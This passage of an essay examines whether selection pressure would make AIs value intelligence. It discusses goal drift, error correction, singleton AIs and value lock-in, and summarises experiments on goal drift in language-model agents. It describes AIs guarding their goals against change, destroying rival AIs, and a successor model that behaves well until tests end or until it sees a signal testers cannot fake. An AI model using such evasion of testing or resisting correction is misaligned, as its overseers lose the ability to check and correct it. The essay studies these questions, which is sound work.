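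When eight of the twelve players started out aggressive and each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, the aggressive attitude won between 52 and 77 per cent of the time. It would have won about 67 per cent of the time by chance, because it started with two-thirds of the players. It did worse than that in nine of the twelve combinations, so selection often worked slightly against aggression, but too weakly to remove it. The method could not show whether several attitudes would coexist, because each simulation ran until one had taken over.

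### One mind with many goals

AIs might merge, which would take cooperation further than people can. Millidge argues that empires have stopped growing partly because rulers depend on other people. A pharaoh who sends a general to conquer new land has to worry that the general will try to replace him. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it, at least over short distances, so it might grow far larger than any empire.

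A merged mind could have more than one goal. Millidge thinks that an AI that doesn't care about paperclips would refuse to join a mind that cares only about them. A commenter replied that the two could bargain. If an AI that wants staples has 1 per cent of the bargaining power, the merged mind could weight paperclips at 99 per cent and staples at 1 per cent, and both AIs might be better off than they would be apart. Competition could then leave a single AI with many of the original goals.

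Such a mind would still face competition among its own parts. Millidge compares the problem to cancer, in which some of the body's cells multiply at the expense of the rest. If parts of the merged mind began copying themselves for their own benefit, those that copied fastest would spread, and the goals the AIs had agreed on could disappear.

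## Can an AI protect its goals and so stop the selection?

A merged mind could guard against this kind of cancer by checking that each of its parts still had the goals the AIs had agreed on. Any AI with a final goal has a similar reason to check its copies, because protecting its goal is one of the basic drives. A commenter on *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* therefore expected the original AI to do two things missing from Berglas's story: spend resources on keeping its values from changing, and destroy AIs with competing goals while they were young.

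If both measures worked, the selection argument would fail. Exact copying would leave no differences within a lineage for selection to act on, and early attacks would remove the rival lineages. A surviving paperclip maximiser might be less efficient than other possible AIs, but it wouldn't have to compete with them.

### Copying a goal exactly

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that the useful question about evolution is how much selection there is. He measures this with the selection term of the Price equation, which is close to zero if a trait hardly varies or hardly affects reproduction. He adds that selection can't accumulate if descendants don't inherit the trait. Yudkowsky is responding to the view that evolution is bound to continue wherever rivals compete for limited resources and pass on their characteristics. He quotes Perry Metzger, who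 compared getting rid of evolution to getting rid of gravitation.

One of his examples is firms, which compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new firms. A spin-off has different managers and resembles its parent only loosely, so after a few generations little remains of whatever made the first firm successful. DNA is copied far more accurately, with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. In his example, a gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population, and DNA is copied accurately enough for the gene to last that long.

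Accurate copying helps evolution by preserving improvements, but perfect copying would stop it, because no new variants would appear. Yudkowsky applies this to microscopic machines that build copies of themselves. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, proposed encrypting the machines' building instructions so that one changed bit would scramble the whole text. A machine with damaged instructions would then produce nothing useful, instead of a slightly different machine.

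A fault in assembly might still get past the encryption. For example, a robot arm that lacks one atom might build another arm that lacks the same atom. Yudkowsky supposes that this lets a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. After 266 doublings, the ordinary devices would outnumber the atoms in the visible universe (about 10^80), but the ratio of faulty devices to ordinary ones would have risen by only two parts in a million.

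An AI's goal is also information that a computer can copy. If an AI makes *N* copies, and each has an independent probability *p* of an error that changes its goal, the chance of at least one such error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

which is roughly *Np* when *Np* is small. With invented error rates and a trillion (10^12) copies, the results are:

| Copies with a changed goal | Expected number among 10^12 copies | Chance of at least one |
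|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^15 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10^12 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10^9 | 1,000 | practically 100% |

Even a thousand changed copies might not matter. Most would probably be broken or have goals that gave them no advantage. If one copy's descendants multiplied 0.1 per cent faster per period than the other copies, they would take about 28,000 periods to grow from one in a trillion to half of the population. The maximiser would have a long time to find and delete them.

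An AI could also make errors rarer by keeping three copies of its goal and always using the version that at least two of them share. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of damage between checks, the chance that two or more are damaged is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance that most are damaged is about one in 10^17. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) relies on this kind of error correction in arguing that AI could preserve a set of values for millions of years. It works only if the faults are independent, so the copies have to be far enough apart that one earthquake can't destroy them all.

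### Learning and redesign

Error correction makes sure that a program runs as written, but an AI that runs as written will still learn, and learning could change what it wants. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would be less dangerous if the AI kept its goal in a separate part of its mind. People seem to hold their values in a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AIs do the same, a new experience could shift their values without any copying error. New concepts could also force an AI to reinterpret its goal, as relativity did for the AI with the lamps.

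Redesign is a larger risk because it changes so much at once. Suppose an AI redesigns itself 100 times, and each redesign has a 1 per cent chance of altering its goal. The chance that its goal survives all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, the AI would have to cut the risk per redesign to about one in 10,000.

An AI that wants to preserve its goals may not be able to, as one of Berglas's commenters noted. It has to predict accurately how a more capable and complex successor will behave. That may be hard, because an AI that could predict everything its successor would do would already be about as capable.

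The older AI doesn't need to predict everything its successor will do, though. A weak chess player can't foresee a grandmaster's moves but can be sure from the grandmaster's earlier games that he or she will try to win. A new AI has no past behavior to judge by. The older AI could test it, but a successor with different goals might behave well until the tests were over.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest making each new version only slightly more capable than its testers and having many testers check each of its decisions. The testers might also be able to read its internal computations. If they can't, the new version could behave well until it saw a signal that they can't fake, such as the factors of a certain enormous number. Anyone can check such factors by multiplying them, but perhaps nobody could find them for use in a test.

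An AI's goal may change when it redesigns itself, but selection begins only when several lines of AIs redesign themselves separately, end up with different goals and compete.

### Drifting until a goal holds

Commenters on *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* disagreed about whether an AI would guard its values. One thought that any sufficiently intelligent agent clearly would. Another objected that the AI would first have to understand that it is part of the physical world. This problem is called "Cartesianism", after Descartes, who held that mind is separate from matter. An AI with this blind spot might not realise that changing a file on a certain disk would change what it wanted. If a fault divided its mind, it might even fight its own copies. The first commenter replied that people don't often drop anvils on their own heads, so they must have solved the problem well enough.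 An AI able to compete for computers would presumably also know that it ran on one.

Another argument was that AIs would end up guarding their values even if they didn't at first. If an AI didn't guard its values, they would keep drifting until they happened to include a wish to prevent further drift, and then the drift would stop.

Suppose that each redesign gives an AI with unguarded values a 1 per cent chance of acquiring a goal that it guards, and that a guarded goal has only a 0.01 per cent chance of being lost. In the long run, AIs will have guarded goals for

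0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0001) ≈ 99 per cent

of the time. This would happen even without competition. The guarded goals could be almost anything, including paperclips, so this argument predicts stable goals without predicting that they will have much to do with intelligence.

The reply was that an AI with precise and permanent values might not survive, because survival may require constant adaptation. Another commenter thought it almost obvious that drift in values would be an advantage, since an AI could make many copies with slightly different values and the fitter copies would spread.

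Both sides could be right, depending on how much guarding a goal slows an AI's growth and how often unguarded AIs start guarding theirs. Suppose unguarded AIs grow by 10 per cent a period and AIs that guard their values grow by 9 per cent. Each period, some unguarded AIs drift into guarding their values, and guarded AIs never go back. If 2 per cent switch each period, the unguarded group grows by only 7.8 per cent, and guarded AIs come to dominate the population. If only 0.1 per cent switch, the unguarded group grows by almost 9.9 per cent and settles at 89 per cent of the population. Guarded AIs come to dominate when the switching rate is above about 0.9 per cent.

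The case for adaptation is weaker if an AI can change its methods without changing its goal. A commenter pointed out that a paperclip maximiser will choose whichever action leads to more paperclips, so it doesn't need new values to adopt a new tactic. It could even imitate an AI whose values drift, if that AI were doing well. But it would have to keep its own values from drifting, because afterwards it might not want to return to making paperclips.

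Berglas expected the drift to end at his super goal of existing. A commenter agreed that the AIs best at existing will continue to exist, but found it misleading to imagine that they would all share a narrow set of values. Fewer values are suicidal than are compatible with survival, so selection might remove the few goals that require an AI to destroy itself and still leave a huge range of others.

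### How many generations selection needs

Selection also takes time. Another commenter on Berglas's post said that if we met an AI that had crossed the universe, we could assume it had been under some evolutionary pressure, but that a newly built AI might do almost anything. Yudkowsky makes a related point about machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the Earth. Evolution requires a large part of the population to die and be replaced repeatedly. If these machines were durable and had nothing left to consume, less than one full generation might pass before the Sun died.

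One answer is that AI generations could be very short. An AI could send out many slightly varied copies of itself, or run simulations of variants to see which did best. The copies would speed up natural selection if they competed freely. In the simulations, however, the AI would choose which variants to keep, so a paperclip maximiser would keep those it expected to produce the most paperclips.

Selection can also have large effects in a single step. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined tiny robots that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If an error removed this circuit from one robot's descendants, they could multiply without limit, even though evolution had built nothing complex. The commenter added that a rare type of space coloniser could come to dominate the frontier if it had been present from the start. Similarly, if people had already built a thousand AIs with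 different goals, competition could begin to select among them at once, without any copying errors.

A single step of selection can only favor goals that already exist. The first powerful AIs would get their goals from training and their developers' choices. For selection to favor wanting intelligence for its own sake, at least one of these AIs would need to have that goal, by chance or design, and get ahead before a rival destroyed it.

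### An AI with no rivals

If one of the first powerful AIs destroyed or controlled all the others, it would become a singleton, an agent that no rival could challenge. Berglas accepts that natural selection would no longer apply to such an AI. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this the strongest argument for the other side, because an AI with a stupid goal would have to win only once.

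Berglas doubts that a singleton would stay unified, because it would run on many computers, with many processes working partly on their own. If one part began improving itself, it would come to dominate the rest, and better components would keep replacing worse ones. Another commenter pointed out that a signal takes longer to travel around the world than to travel a metre, so copies of the singleton in different cities might become something like its children.

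Distance seems a weak reason to expect a split on Earth. Light can travel halfway around the planet in about a fifteenth of a second, so copies of the AI could compare their goals many times a day. A better theorem prover wouldn't divide the AI either, because the same prover can serve any goal. Subordinate AIs are a more serious danger. A commenter on the 2026 essay imagined an AI that was expert at turning living matter into paperclips but overestimated its ability to train other systems to follow its goals. Those systems could have different goals and some power of their own, and competition would start again.

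The essay replies differently, arguing that a singleton can't stop thinking because it has to repair itself, police its descendants, watch for anything new and prepare for threats that it can't fully model. It concludes that an AI would remain under pressure to be intelligent even after eliminating its rivals.

A singleton, meaning an AI with no rivals, may need to do a lot of thinking, but it can do all of it for the sake of paperclips. It also can't lose to an AI that loves thinking for its own sake, since no such rival exists. If it thinks too little, an accident it failed to foresee might destroy it. That would end its goal, but it wouldn't leave an intelligence-seeking AI in its place.

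The essay also argues that the idea of a permanent paperclip singleton is contradictory, because the AI would have to be reflective enough to defeat everyone else yet never notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the AI could notice this and keep its goal, just as many parents know that evolution explains their love for their children and still love them.

### Keeping values fixed for a million years

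Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine how a singleton, or something close to one, might keep its goals. They argue that AI could make it technically feasible to lock in a wide variety of values, but they mostly leave aside how likely lock-in is. *What is lock in* gives an earlier definition by Riedel, under which values are locked in if a singleton holds them and they don't change over time.

They imagine an institution with uncontested military and economic power, in which AIs do all the essential work. It could limit drift in several ways:

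- It could often reset its AIs to an earlier state that it had thoroughly tested.
- It could store AIs that understood its original values, and start up fresh copies of them to judge difficult cases.
- It could give those copies the evidence in different orders and see whether they reached the same verdict.
- It could have AIs that had learned little supervise those that had learned a great deal.

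Voting among copies works well against random drift. If each copy has an independent 10 per cent chance of judging a case wrongly, a majority of nine copies will be wrong less than once in a thousand cases. Voting doesn't help if the same argument persuades all nine. The three authors suggest that a very cautious institution could keep its AIs away from such arguments, or even stop all progress in philosophy or technology.

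They consider their arguments about storing values and resisting attack solid, but are less sure that AIs would stay loyal for so long. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

Their case requires a way to give AIs the intended goals, which nobody yet has. But they point out that a dominant institution could use a slow and inefficient method, because it could stop anyone from using AIs with other goals. So even if a fixed goal is a handicap, as the 2026 essay claims, it stops mattering once its holder is dominant. The main exception is an encounter with aliens, because an institution that had given up new technology to protect its values might lose to a civilisation that hadn't.

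Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add an argument that resembles the one about drift. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, it will almost certainly do so eventually, and selection can act only until then. Suppose the chance is one in 10,000 each year, and a handicap lowers paperclip maximisers' log growth rate by 0.0001 a year. They would take about 46,000 years to fall from half of the population to 1 per cent. The chance that the society had not entered such a state by then would also be only about 1 per cent.

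### Goal drift in existing AI systems

Researchers have measured goal drift in AI agents based on language models, although the goals came from written instructions, not training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals required different stocks. The models then received news and emails that favoured the other goal, but no direct orders to switch goals.

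The drift score ran from 0 to 1 and compared each run with one that had no such pressure. If a model put 80 per cent of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score was 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, average scores after 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to pursue profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to reduce emissions. A firmer prompt, which told models to ignore the other goal completely, reduced drift considerably. More capable models didn't always drift less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had the highest scores, above 0.9, when the plain prompt told them to pursue profit.

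A second test bears on Land's claim that means turn into ends. The models' goal was to reduce emissions, but their instructions were to make money first as a step towards it, then switch to reducing emissions once the fund was large enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, although in the hardest versions it failed to sell a few of the stocks it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. In a version with added pressure, it usually stated a goal closer to profit when the researchers asked for its goal.

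Arike and colleagues suspect that the models were mostly repeating a pattern. When the researchers replaced the earlier quarters with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was much lower in most cases. When they replaced only the model's own earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose as the nonsense accumulated. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, the models kept pursuing profit out of something like habit after the reason for it had gone, and they might have done the same with any other temporary goal.

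Newer models do better on the original test. A follow-up paper, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), reports that seven newer models or variants kept to the goal of profit almost perfectly for 30 quarters under pressure. These models then took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, with a record of its actions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further in the same direction. Models that reason at length before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

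In a harder version, where the temporary goal lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the other models identified the right goal and bought the right stocks with new money, but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. Models recovered much more easily in a simulated emergency room, where their instructions were to put insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment only ten times and each emergency-room experiment five times, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

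The follow-up shows that one AI can pass a changed goal to another through a written record, even when the two are different models. Checking the copied weights would not detect this inheritance. The inheritance may be easy to interrupt, though, because a fresh copy that never sees the record has no pattern to continue. Both experiments used a simple choice between two goals, and goals that a model acquires in training might be more or less stable. Neither experiment gave drifting agents more money or successors than faithful ones, so the results can't show whether drift would help an AI compete.
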